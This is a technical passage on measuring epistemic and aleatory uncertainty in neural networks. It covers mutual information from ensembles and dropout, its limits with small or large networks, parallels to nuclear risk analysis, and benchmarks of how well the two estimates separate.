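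A single network with dropout turned off produces only one probability vector, so its mutual information is always zero. Engineers need to average the probabilities rather than the raw scores, because the identity doesn't hold for averaged scores. They should also check the units before comparing published values, since many researchers use base-2 logarithms and report bits (one bit is 0.693 nats).

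The table gives the result for several sets of predictions about one scan, in nats.

| Probability of "tumour" from the separate networks | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 60%, half 40% | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| Half 99%, half 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Four at 99%, one at 1% | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.453 |
| All 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

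Mutual information is higher for the split in the third row than for the agreement in the first, but it is low when networks disagree without much confidence. The networks in the second row favour opposite diagnoses, but their score is only about 3% of the score for a confident split. The score is much higher than this when just one network in five confidently disagrees with the others.

In the last row mutual information is zero even if all the networks are wrong, because the true label appears nowhere in the formula.

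### Comparison with probability of frequency

An ensemble corresponds to the risk analyst's distribution $\pi(p)$ over failure rates. Its members' predictions are a rough sample from a second-order distribution, and their spread represents missing knowledge.

The two fields summarise the spread differently. In relative terms, the distribution for the explosive valves was wider than the one for the station-blackout generators, but its mutual information is lower. The formula gives 0.0012 nats for the station-blackout generators, 0.0007 for the valves and 0.0000066 for the emergency generators.

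The reversal happens because mutual information here is close to $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of trials rather than failures, and the valves had more trials. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) proves more generally that mutual information eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as training data accumulate, provided the model can represent the truth and some technical conditions hold.

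The two summaries can differ greatly for very rare events. Suppose half of an ensemble gives a dangerous disease a probability of one in a million and the other half gives it one in a thousand. Among a million such patients, the first half predicts one case and the second a thousand, which a risk analyst would call a thousandfold disagreement. But the mutual information is 0.00034 nats, almost 60 times smaller than for the networks whose predictions were split between 60% and 40%.

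The calculation is correct. One positive diagnosis would almost settle which half is right, but the averaged prediction is that only one patient in 2,000 will have the disease. The other 1,999 diagnoses would be negative, and each would reveal very little. Mutual information measures how much information one label is expected to provide and does not account for the harm of a missed case.

### Variance and the contribution of each class

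Some researchers use softmax variance instead of computing entropies. Softmax variance is the variance of each class's probability across the separate predictions, averaged over the classes. Smith and Gal explain why this rougher score often works. They replace each $\log p$ in the formula for mutual information with $p - 1$, the first term of its Taylor series around 1. This gives the sum of the class variances, which is the softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes, a constant factor that doesn't affect AUROC.

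For networks split between 60% and 40%, the summed variance is 0.0200 and the mutual information is 0.0201. For networks split between 99% and 1%, the summed variance is 0.480 and the mutual information is 0.637, so the approximation is still usable. But $p - 1$ approximates $\log p$ poorly when $p$ is small. For the rare disease, the summed variance is 0.0000005, which is nearly 700 times too low.

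Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, use a better approximation and split it by class. They expand the entropy around the average prediction instead, which gives

$$I \approx \sum_c C_c, \qquad C_c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{2\,\bar p_c}$$

Dividing by the average probability matters because a rare class can't have a large variance. If a class's average probability is 1%, its variance is below 0.01 however much the networks disagree. With two classes the variances are always equal, so they don't show which class is in doubt. In the disease example, the new formula gives 0.00025 for "disease" and about 2,000 times less for "no disease", so nearly all the measured disagreement is in the rare class. The total is still as small as before.

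Toure and Stephens tested the measure on retinal photographs graded for eye damage from diabetes. Two of the four grades were serious enough to require treatment. A Bayesian network made 30 predictions per image, and the researchers simulated a clinic that refers the most uncertain images to a doctor. When the network kept 80% of the images and the clinic chose the rest by mutual information, the network labelled 33.9% of the serious cases it kept as safe. Choosing by the larger of the two serious grades' $C_c$ values lowered this to 30.2%. Across all possible shares of referred images, the area under the curve of missed cases was 0.436 with mutual information and 0.285 with $C_c$.

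Part of that gain could come from separating out the serious grades, which ordinary mutual information doesn't do. However, mutual information calculated only for the serious grades did slightly worse than the ordinary version, at 0.452, so the weighting seems to matter too. The improvement also depended on the source of the predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout, the weighted score had an area of 0.419 against 0.425 for mutual information, a difference well within the margin of error. A more elaborate score, which also accounts for whether probability moves between safe and serious grades from one prediction to the next, did much better with dropout, at 0.197.

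The approximation can be far too high. If one network in 1,000 is certain of a class and the others rule it out, $C_c$ for that class is about 0.5, while the whole mutual information is 0.008. Toure and Stephens therefore add a check based on skewness, which measures how lopsided the predictions are around their average. The check flags this case but would miss the error in the disease example. The predictions there lie symmetrically around their average, so the skewness is zero, even though the approximation is about a quarter too low.

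Comparing the networks in pairs, instead of comparing each with the average, can also make a score more sensitive. Gillis and Trappenberg describe such a measure, the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the rare disease it is 0.0017, five times the mutual information. However, the measure is unstable, because it becomes infinite if one network gives zero probability to a class and another does not. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of networks.

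### A ceiling set by the averaged prediction

Expected entropy can't be negative, so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. With two classes, an averaged prediction of 99% has an entropy of 0.056, so mutual information is at most 0.056. It reaches that limit when 99 of 100 networks assign a probability of 1 to one class and the last assigns a probability of 1 to the other. A hospital that set its warning threshold at 0.1 would therefore never get a warning about a scan with an averaged prediction of 99% or more.

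Smith and Gal point out that an attacker who pushes the averaged prediction towards certainty also lowers the maximum value that mutual information can take.

### Conflict and ignorance

A measure of missing knowledge should be highest when nothing is known. Wimmer and colleagues made this one of several axioms for uncertainty measures and showed that mutual information violates it. They represent complete ignorance about a two-class problem by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average prediction is then 50/50, with a predictive entropy of 0.693. The expected entropy is 0.5, so mutual information is the difference, 0.193. If half the networks in an ensemble predict 99% and the other half 1%, mutual information is more than three times as high, although the ensemble has narrowed the probability down to two values.

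The same numbers apply to someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias, so the formula classifies 72% of that person's uncertainty as aleatory before any toss. If the coin turns out to have two heads, none of the uncertainty was aleatory. Expected entropy is the learner's current estimate of the randomness, and Wimmer and colleagues stress that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true amount.

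They conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. For choosing training data, one can defend it on its original terms, since a single label teaches more when the candidates make sharply opposed predictions than when they are spread evenly. That defence is less help to the hospital, which wants to know whether the classifier has any basis for its answer.

Another of the axioms requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same if beliefs move up or down the probability scale without changing their spread. Mutual information violates this too. Two networks that give probabilities of 45% and 55% have a mutual information of 0.005, and two that give 0% and 10% have 0.036, seven times as much. Whether this is a fault is debatable. Jain and Bates consider it reasonable, because more data can remove uncertainty about an outcome that is in fact nearly certain. Toure and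 Stephens accept the same violation in their own measure, because a score that ignored position on the scale would again be insensitive to rare classes.

The third violation that Wimmer and colleagues list looks like a mistake. They state that mutual information can fail to rise when beliefs spread out around an unchanged average. But predictive entropy depends only on the average, so it stays the same, while expected entropy falls because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it has to rise. The example they give compares beliefs that average 0.7 with beliefs that average 0.5, so it doesn't test the axiom. Toure and Stephens repeat the claim and count it in favour of their own measure.

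A deeper objection is that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty can understate aleatory uncertainty. Suppose total and epistemic uncertainty are measured on the same scale and both start at its maximum, as seems right for a learner with no data. The difference is then zero, even if the learner is predicting tosses of a fair coin. Wimmer and colleagues infer that for any measures with these properties, total uncertainty cannot equal the sum of its epistemic and aleatory parts when there is some real randomness. At best, the difference would be a lower bound on aleatory uncertainty.

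### The effect of a small number of networks

The formulas so far apply to any number of networks, but a handful can produce only some of the values that a full posterior would allow. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, work out the limits for $N$ predictions and $C$ classes. Mutual information can't exceed

$$\log \min(C, N)$$

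Mutual information measures the information shared between the label and the identity of the network. A quantity with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log k$ nats, so with $C$ possible labels and $N$ possible networks, mutual information can't exceed the smaller of $\log C$ and $\log N$. For an ensemble of five networks, it can't exceed 1.609 nats, even on a task with 1,000 classes, where the predictive entropy can reach 6.908 nats.

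There are also gaps below this ceiling. If five networks are all completely certain and there are two classes, they can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so mutual information can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673. To get a positive value below 0.500, at least one network has to be less than certain, which raises the expected entropy, so the two parts can't vary independently.

If four of the five networks are certain there is no tumour and the fifth gives "tumour" a probability of 10%, the predictive entropy is 0.098, of which 0.065 is expected entropy and 0.033 is mutual information. With five networks and two classes, no other set of predictions with the same predictive entropy has higher mutual information, so the formula must attribute about two thirds of the uncertainty to chance. With a hundred networks, 98 could be certain there is no tumour and two certain there is one. The average prediction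 would be the same, but all 0.098 would be mutual information.

Christensen and colleagues show that this coupling occurs where expected entropy is at most $\log(2)/N$, where $N$ is the number of networks. This limit is 0.139 for five networks and 0.007 for a hundred. The exact shape of the forbidden region depends on a conjecture that they prove only for two classes, though their simulations support it for more. Confident classifiers produce many predictions in this range. The researchers think the coupling contributes to epistemic collapse, the shrinking of mutual information as networks grow.

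Small samples also bias the score downwards. Suppose half of all the networks one could train give "tumour" a probability of 1 and half give it a probability of 0, so that the true mutual information is 0.693. Two networks will agree half the time, giving a score of zero, so the average score for an ensemble of two is 0.347. For an ensemble of five, the average is 0.577. An ensemble of ten will therefore score higher on average than an ensemble of five, even if nothing else has changed.

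Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, a standard statistical correction. It recalculates the score with each network left out in turn and combines the results:

$$I_{\text{corrected}} = N\, I_N - (N-1) \times \text{average of the leave-one-out scores}$$

The correction uses predictions that are already available, so it needs no more forward passes. In the two-network example, it doubles every score and raises the average to exactly 0.693. Each score is then either 0 or 1.386, which is twice the maximum mutual information for two classes. The correction is therefore more useful for comparing averages across ensembles of different sizes than for judging a single scan.

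## Which kinds of ignorance mutual information leaves out

The jackknife estimates the score that a very large ensemble of the same kind would give. Even in that ensemble, the members could disagree only because of differences in their training. In a deep ensemble, these are usually the random starting weights and the order of the training images. Monte Carlo dropout varies less, because all its predictions come from one set of trained weights with different units switched off. The hospital's networks share the same training scans, labels, architecture and training method, so none of these can make them disagree.

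### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) lists five reasons why a trained model can differ from the truth. One, approximation error, arises when the architecture can't represent the truth, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Large enough neural networks can represent almost any function, so *Position* gives more attention to estimation bias, a consistent gap between the model that training produces and the best one the architecture could represent. It arises because training data are finite and because engineers use regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, to stop a network from memorising noise. The same penalty can make the network smooth over real detail.

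Data uncertainty exists because training on a different sample of patients would have produced a different network. Procedural uncertainty exists because training on the same patients with a different random seed would also have produced a different network, and it remains even with unlimited data. Distributional uncertainty arises when new inputs come from a different source from the training data, such as the hospital's third make of scanner.

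A deep ensemble's disagreement mostly reflects procedural uncertainty. If a prediction $\hat y$ depends on the training data $D$ and the seed $s$, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat y)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat y]\big)$$

The first term is the variance between seeds on the same data, and the second is the variance between datasets after averaging over seeds. All members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their disagreement can't include the second term. Neither term includes bias, because an error that every network makes adds nothing to the variance.

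Jain and Bates measured how much mutual information the missing data term would add. They gave the training examples random weights, trained an ensemble on the reweighted data, and repeated this with new weights. On four classification tasks, the mutual information they attributed to reweighting was 0.21 to 0.55 times the part they attributed to seeds. If we combine their averages, an ordinary ensemble would capture nearly four fifths of the total on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but just over half on a set of 900 skin-lesion photographs. Medical datasets are often small, so the second figure is more relevant to the hospital.

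Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty. This is a fair reading of their results, and it makes omitting data uncertainty look less serious than Jiménez and colleagues suggest. But Jain and Bates assume that the model can represent the truth, so we can't learn anything about bias from their comparison.

### An error classified as noise

To study bias, Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial problem to which they knew the answer. Each data point followed

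$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise}$$

where the noise had a standard deviation of $x^2$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$ the curve goes through more than seven cycles, with very little noise. Beyond 0.4 it bends gently, but the noise is large. A good method should therefore give high epistemic and low aleatory uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right.

Each network in the ensemble predicted both a mean and a variance. On the left, regularisation kept the networks from following the true curve. Their estimates of aleatory uncertainty were far too high there, and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low.

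The reason is that a network learns its variance from the gaps between its own predictions and the data. If the true curve is $f(x)$, the noise variance is $\sigma^2(x)$ and the network predicts $\hat f(x)$, the variance that best fits those gaps is

$$\sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

At $x = 0.1$ the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. A network that fit a flat line through the oscillations near that point would estimate the standard deviation at about 0.7, because it can't distinguish missed oscillations from noise. If all the networks fit the same flat line, their means would be identical and the epistemic estimate would be zero.

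The same thing can happen in classification. Suppose the edge of a faint shadow shows whether it is a tumour or a scar, but the networks have all learned to ignore edges. Each gives "tumour" 50%, so the formula counts all 0.693 nats as aleatory, although a radiologist who looked at the edge could tell which it is. Predictive entropy is still high, so a warning based on total uncertainty would work. If the networks all made the same confident mistake instead, predictive entropy and mutual information would both be low.

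Jiménez and colleagues found the same problem with other methods and on a real regression dataset. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but mutual information is not always a lower bound. Wimmer and colleagues' example showed that a few networks with sharply conflicting predictions can have higher mutual information than a state of complete ignorance.

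### How well the nuclear categories fit

Nuclear analysts divide epistemic uncertainty into doubts about the numbers in a model, about its form, and about what it omits. The five sources fit these categories reasonably well.

| Source | What would have to vary for it to appear as disagreement | Nearest nuclear category |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural uncertainty | Random seed | Parameter |
| Data uncertainty | Training examples | Parameter |
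| Estimation bias | Training method, such as the strength of regularisation | Model |
| Approximation error | Architecture | Model |
| Distributional uncertainty | How the networks extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs | Completeness |

On this analogy, the mutual information of an ordinary ensemble captures part of parameter uncertainty and little of model uncertainty. It captures completeness uncertainty only by chance, because ordinary training does nothing to make the networks disagree about inputs missing from the training data.

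A Bayesian could object to the word "accident". In an exact posterior, many different functions remain plausible wherever there are no data, so they should disagree about unfamiliar inputs. In practice, networks often do extrapolate differently, which could explain the ninefold rise that Kendall and Gal saw when they moved from images of roads to images of rooms. But five networks trained in the same way are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of the plausible functions, so they may all extrapolate in the same direction.

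The analogy is also loose in other ways. A valve's failure rate has a physical meaning, and engineers can learn more about it by testing the valve, whereas a single network weight means little by itself, and two quite different sets of weights can produce the same predictions. Procedural uncertainty has no close equivalent in nuclear risk assessment. An analyst who reruns a risk calculation on the same data gets the same answer apart from sampling error, so the nearest comparison may be two teams of analysts who reach different results from the same records.

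The line between parameter and model uncertainty is even less clear for neural networks than for power plants. Trained from different starting weights, one copy of a network might learn to recognise tumours by their edges and another by their brightness. A risk analyst would probably call these rival models, so an ensemble of such copies covers some model uncertainty, though not the alternatives that its training never produces.

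Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position*, propose a separate category for the completeness problem, which they call domain uncertainty. They start from the joint probability of an input $x$ and its label $y$ given the training data:

$$p(x, y \mid D) = p(x \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D)$$

The first factor describes how plausible the input is, and the second describes which label it should have. Mutual information uses only the second. Every network could agree on the most likely breed for the cat on the dog-breed website, because none of them calculates how likely a cat is to appear among the photos.

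Nuclear analysts deal with model uncertainty by repeating the calculation with a credible alternative model. The hospital could similarly add a network with a different architecture, or one trained with weaker regularisation. Jiménez and colleagues also recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and using several uncertainty methods together.

### Confident predictions about meaningless images

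Smith and Gal looked for inputs on which dropout fails to detect a classifier's ignorance. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Theirs used only two numbers, so every point on a plane corresponded to an image. They could generate the image at each point, run it through a dropout classifier and plot the uncertainty.

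Smith and Gal's map looked sensible near the real digits. Mutual information was low between two groups of digits, where the images were ambiguous but familiar. Farther out, the map had "holes", areas where the images were nonsense but the classifier was confident. It classified one meaningless blot as a 2. The map also had large areas far from any training data where predictive entropy was high and mutual information was low, so under the formula, doubt about a meaningless image would count as due to chance.

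They attribute the holes to dropout sampling only networks close to one trained solution. If that solution gives a confident prediction for a blot, slightly altered versions of it probably will too. When they trained several dropout networks from different starting weights and pooled the predictions, some of the holes shrank. They judged this by eye from one pair of maps and gave no detection rate, so the experiment shows that the holes exist but not how often a real classifier's inputs would fall in one.

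### Epistemic collapse

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) found that larger networks disagreed less than smaller ones. One might expect the opposite, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath trained simple networks of many widths on training sets of many sizes, using ensembles of ten and dropout with 30 passes. On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to peak. For a given training set, the larger networks were still more accurate.

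Fellaji and Pennerath then tried to use the score to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. This worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data. For large networks trained on little data, AUROC fell below 0.5, so the unfamiliar images tended to have lower scores than the familiar ones. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, which epistemic collapse doesn't explain. They were still looking for the cause.

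In 2024 Andreas Kirsch proposed that a large network may itself act like an ensemble. As Christensen and colleagues explain the idea, averaging inside each network leaves less disagreement between networks, and Kirsch's experiments with wider networks and with ensembles of ensembles are consistent with this.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose half of all small networks give a 100% probability that a scan shows a tumour, and the other half give 0%. A very large ensemble of them has a mutual information of 0.693. Now suppose each member is instead a big network whose prediction is the average of ten such small networks. Most members will give a probability between 30% and 70%. The ensemble's average is still 50%, but mutual information drops to 0.053 and expected entropy rises from zero to 0.640. Under the formula, 92% of the uncertainty now counts as chance,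 although there is no new information about the scan.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) reach a related conclusion mathematically in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study ensembles of models with more parameters than they need to fit their training data. The variance between members of such an ensemble indicates how much the predictions would change with greater capacity, which they argue is not uncertainty in any conventional sense. If they are right, disagreement should shrink as the models grow, because further growth would change the predictions less. Their exact results hold only for a simplified class of models.

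Christensen and colleagues add the geometric explanation from their work on small ensembles, in which very confident predictions leave little room for mutual information, though they don't regard it as the only cause. They tested this explanation on EfficientNets of four sizes, from 4.02 million to 40.76 million parameters, trained on seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or MNIST. The other three classes served as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew, mutual information fell faster than expected entropy, which also fell, and mutual information's share of predictive entropy dropped to about 20%.

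Yet accuracy improved, and so did the detection of unfamiliar inputs. These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. But if every score fell to a tenth of its former value, an alarm with a fixed threshold of 0.1 would no longer go off for an input that used to score 0.5. A hospital that replaced its classifier with a larger one would therefore need to choose its threshold again, even if the new score ranked scans better.

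The result also fits Fellaji and Pennerath's finding that large networks detected unfamiliar images well when they had enough training data. Low mutual information in a large network therefore does not by itself show that the score has failed, since it may be low partly because the network makes better predictions. The dangerous case is a large network trained on little data, where the score is low and the ranking is also poor.

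Size isn't the only cause of collapse. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that process data such as molecules and road maps by passing information between neighbouring points. Independently trained networks made very similar predictions. On classification tasks, an ensemble gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% more in well-known image studies. The gains were no larger when the test data differed from the training data.

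Vieira and colleagues got their worst result when predicting traffic speeds on a road network. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, yet its predictions scored worse than a baseline that ignored the input and always gave the same average and spread. The ensemble members made similar predictions, which the researchers attribute to neighbours exchanging information. This exchange smooths every member's predictions in the same way. In nuclear risk assessment, this is model uncertainty, because the assumption is built into the architecture and new random seeds don't vary it.

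### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) examined larger ones in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, using 77 public language models and 98 small ones of their own. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Some of this loss, $E$, is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest reflects the model's ignorance, at least if its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that tokens given a probability of 70% turn up 70% of the time.

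If $\bar L$ is the average loss of the separate models and $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their pooled prediction, the avoidable loss has two parts:

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}) + (L_{\text{ens}} - E)$$

The first part is the improvement from pooling, which is possible only if the models disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it visible. The second part is the error that remains after pooling. It includes every mistake the models share, and no measure of disagreement can detect it.

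Several models could ignore the preceding text and give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. They would be perfectly calibrated, and because their predictions would be identical, mutual information would be zero. All their uncertainty would therefore count as aleatory, even though they would have missed nearly all the information in the context.

Both parts shrink as models grow, but at different rates. In one family of models trained on web text, the visible part fell in proportion to $N^{-0.162}$ and the invisible part to $N^{-0.240}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. With ten times as many parameters, the visible part falls by 31% and the invisible part by 42%. Disagreement between models therefore shrinks with size but makes up a growing share of the two parts combined. The exact share is uncertain because $E$ is unknown, and under some estimates of $E$ the share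 grows only slowly.

This is consistent with the falling share in Christensen and colleagues' experiment because the two teams used different denominators. Christensen and colleagues divided mutual information by all the uncertainty in a prediction, including real randomness, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divided disagreement by avoidable loss alone. As models learn more, real randomness makes up more of the total, so the first share can fall while the second rises.

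Networks steadily improve as parameters are added, which also casts doubt on the idea that approximation error is negligible in large networks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute much of the ignorance that mutual information misses to limited capacity, and no ensemble of equally small models can reveal that part.

Disagreement was still informative. It could be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary text, and among the larger public models it predicted avoidable loss in particular contexts better than a single model's entropy did. The researchers estimated that loss by comparing each model with a bigger one, so this test would also have missed any error that the bigger model shared.

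Training several large models from scratch is expensive, and a cheaper option is to train one for a while and then split it into copies that see the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their own small models. If $b$ is the fraction of training that the copies share, the fraction of disagreement lost was about

$$0.857\, b^{0.445}$$

Model copies that separated halfway through training showed about 63% less disagreement than independent models. When models already had different starting weights, also changing the data order increased disagreement by only about 4%.

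Many engineers have their models share even more training. They take a finished model, keep its weights fixed, and train several sets of small added weights, a technique called LoRA. According to the formula, full copies that separated after 62.5% of training disagreed about 30% as much as independent models would. LoRA pairs from the same point disagreed a quarter to half as much as the full copies, or roughly 8% to 15% as much as independent models would.

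Vision models have a similar problem. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) splits mutual information into a part from the backbone, the large pretrained body of a network, and a part from the smaller components that vary. If an image is unfamiliar because the backbone can't represent it, the disagreement that would reveal this belongs to the first part, which is missing when all ensemble members share one backbone. The paper therefore predicts weak detection of unfamiliar inputs, and its experiments on pretrained vision networks match that prediction.

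Varying the smaller components more can help. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), five output modules with different settings gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen with identical settings. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026). Their ensemble members combine the same learned directions in different proportions, which adds less than 1% to the number of parameters. They report results comparable to separately trained networks. A shared backbone may be good enough for some tasks, but comparing members that share it can't reveal errors built into it.

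Engineers also can't fix the problem just by training for more disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty for agreement, which increased disagreement at every model size but made the individual models worse, largely cancelling the extra benefit of pooling them. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training several classifiers on one another's predictions, and proves that its training objective lowers an upper limit on their mutual information. Mutual information would fall whether the classifiers became more accurate by exchanging what they had learned or adopted one another's mistakes.

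## Whether the two estimates separate in trained networks

Mutual information could miss much of a network's ignorance and still be useful, if only ignorance raised it. Expected entropy, the other half of the formula, would likewise have to rise only because of randomness. Separating ignorance from randomness matters because they call for different responses. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) describe two photographs that a classifier can't label reliably. One clearly shows an object that is unfamiliar to the classifier but that a person might recognise. In the other, something blocks the view, so a person can't help and somebody has to take a new picture. In the hospital, the first case would call for a radiologist and the second for a biopsy.

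De Jong and colleagues set four requirements. The first two, which they call consistency, are that mutual information should rise when knowledge is missing and expected entropy should rise when outcomes become more random. The other two, which they call orthogonality, are that mutual information should not change with added randomness and expected entropy should not change with missing knowledge. Consistency alone is easy to achieve without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. A program could report predictive entropy, the sum of the two estimates, as both of them, because it rises in both situations.

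### Blended digits

An early experiment by Smith and Gal supports the formula. They blended pairs of handwritten MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels of a 1 and a 7 gives a double exposure that nobody would write. The second method uses an autoencoder to average the two digits in compressed form and decode the result into a single plausible digit that could be either. A network trained on MNIST has seen digits like the decoded one, so a good epistemic measure should stay low for it and rise for the double exposure.

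Mutual information behaved this way in sequences of blends from one digit to another, staying roughly constant for the decoded digits and peaking clearly for the double exposures. Predictive entropy rose in both sequences wherever the class was in doubt. Halfway blends of 3,000 random pairs showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that mutual information can meet both of its own requirements, at least on MNIST and with blends that look nothing like real digits. But Smith and Gal compared it with predictive entropy rather than expected entropy, so their plots don't show whether the aleatory estimate was unaffected by how unusual the blends were.

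### Estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) studied both estimates on a much larger scale in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested 18 of them on ImageNet. The other had memory and stability problems on ImageNet and ran only on CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, produce a second-order distribution, which the entropy formula can split. The rest give a single score.

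For each of the twelve, the researchers computed the rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information across the test images. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. An image with a high value of one estimate nearly always had a high value of the other, so the second estimate added little information. Deliberately adding epistemic uncertainty to the data did not lower the correlations much.

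Some correlation between the epistemic and aleatory estimates is unavoidable. ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images, so a network should have higher epistemic uncertainty on them. To measure this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues used the disagreement between human annotators as the true ambiguity of each image and correlated it with the networks' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45, so they concluded that the formulas cause the correlations above 0.78 between the two estimates.

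The 0.45 is a weaker limit than it looks, partly because it comes from a different way of splitting the uncertainty, the Bregman decomposition, which can use loss functions other than the logarithmic one. Human disagreement is also a rough measure of ambiguity, and almost all the methods tested predicted it with a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46. Noise in this measure lowers every correlation with it, so the real overlap between ambiguity and ignorance in ImageNet could be well above 0.45.

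Their other argument avoids this problem. They paired the uncertainty score of an ordinary single network with a score that measures how far an image lies from the training images in a network's internal representation. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The distance score was practically unrelated to human disagreement, yet it was the best at detecting corrupted images, probably because they had trained it on corruptions of the same kind. Two useful scores can therefore be only weakly correlated on ImageNet.

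### Changing one source at a time

De Jong and colleagues reject correlation as a test. If ambiguous images are also the rare ones, two perfect estimates would be correlated, and a low correlation would indicate error. They prefer to vary one source of uncertainty, hold the other fixed, and see which estimate changes.

One experiment varied the amount of training data from 1% to 100% of a dataset. Training on less data leaves a network with less knowledge but doesn't make the images more ambiguous, so mutual information should rise and expected entropy should stay level. The other experiment replaced the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples with random ones. This adds randomness without removing any images, so expected entropy should rise and mutual information should stay roughly level, except at the extreme where nothing is left to learn. Theory supports this expectation about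 mutual information in one simple case. For the valves and generators, mutual information after $n$ trials was close to $1/(2n)$ whatever the failure rate, so a component with more random behaviour would have had about the same score.

They combined the results into a single error. Let $u_a$ and $u_e$ be the average aleatory and epistemic estimates, and let $U_a$ and $U_e$ be the loss of accuracy caused by random labels and by missing data. With $\rho$ for the ordinary correlation coefficient, the error is

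$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

A perfect separation scores 0. The program that prints predictive entropy twice would score 0.5 at best, because its first two terms would be 0 and its last two would be 1.

De Jong and colleagues ran both experiments on two image collections, chemical measurements of wines, and recordings of brain signals. With the entropy formula, the average error was 0.460 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.434 for deep ensembles, not far below 0.5. It was lowest, at 0.363, for Flipout, which draws the weights of one layer at random from a learned distribution. Kendall and Gal's approach, based on the variance of the raw scores, did worse with every method, with average errors between 0.507 and 0.729.

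The researchers name deep ensembles trained from scratch as the best current method. Their figures for these four datasets don't support that, since ensembles came first on none and last on CIFAR-10. The case for ensembles rests on ImageNet, where an ensemble trained from scratch had an error of 0.248. The absolute values of its correlations were as follows.

| Estimate | With accuracy lost through missing data | With accuracy lost through random labels |
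|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.974 (should be 1) | 0.015 (should be 0) |
| Expected entropy | 0.947 (should be 0) | 0.999 (should be 1) |

Mutual information responded almost only to epistemic uncertainty, as it should, which is the strongest evidence in its favour from a large dataset. Expected entropy should respond only to aleatory uncertainty, but it responded to both kinds. This could partly explain the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found, because two estimates will move together even if only one of them responds to both kinds of uncertainty.

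On CIFAR-10, expected entropy also usually moved in the wrong direction, rising as the training set grew. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a small training set and then make confident predictions about everything. A hospital with few scans would therefore get a low aleatory estimate and might conclude that its diagnoses involve little inherent randomness, when the estimate is low because its networks were trained on too few scans.

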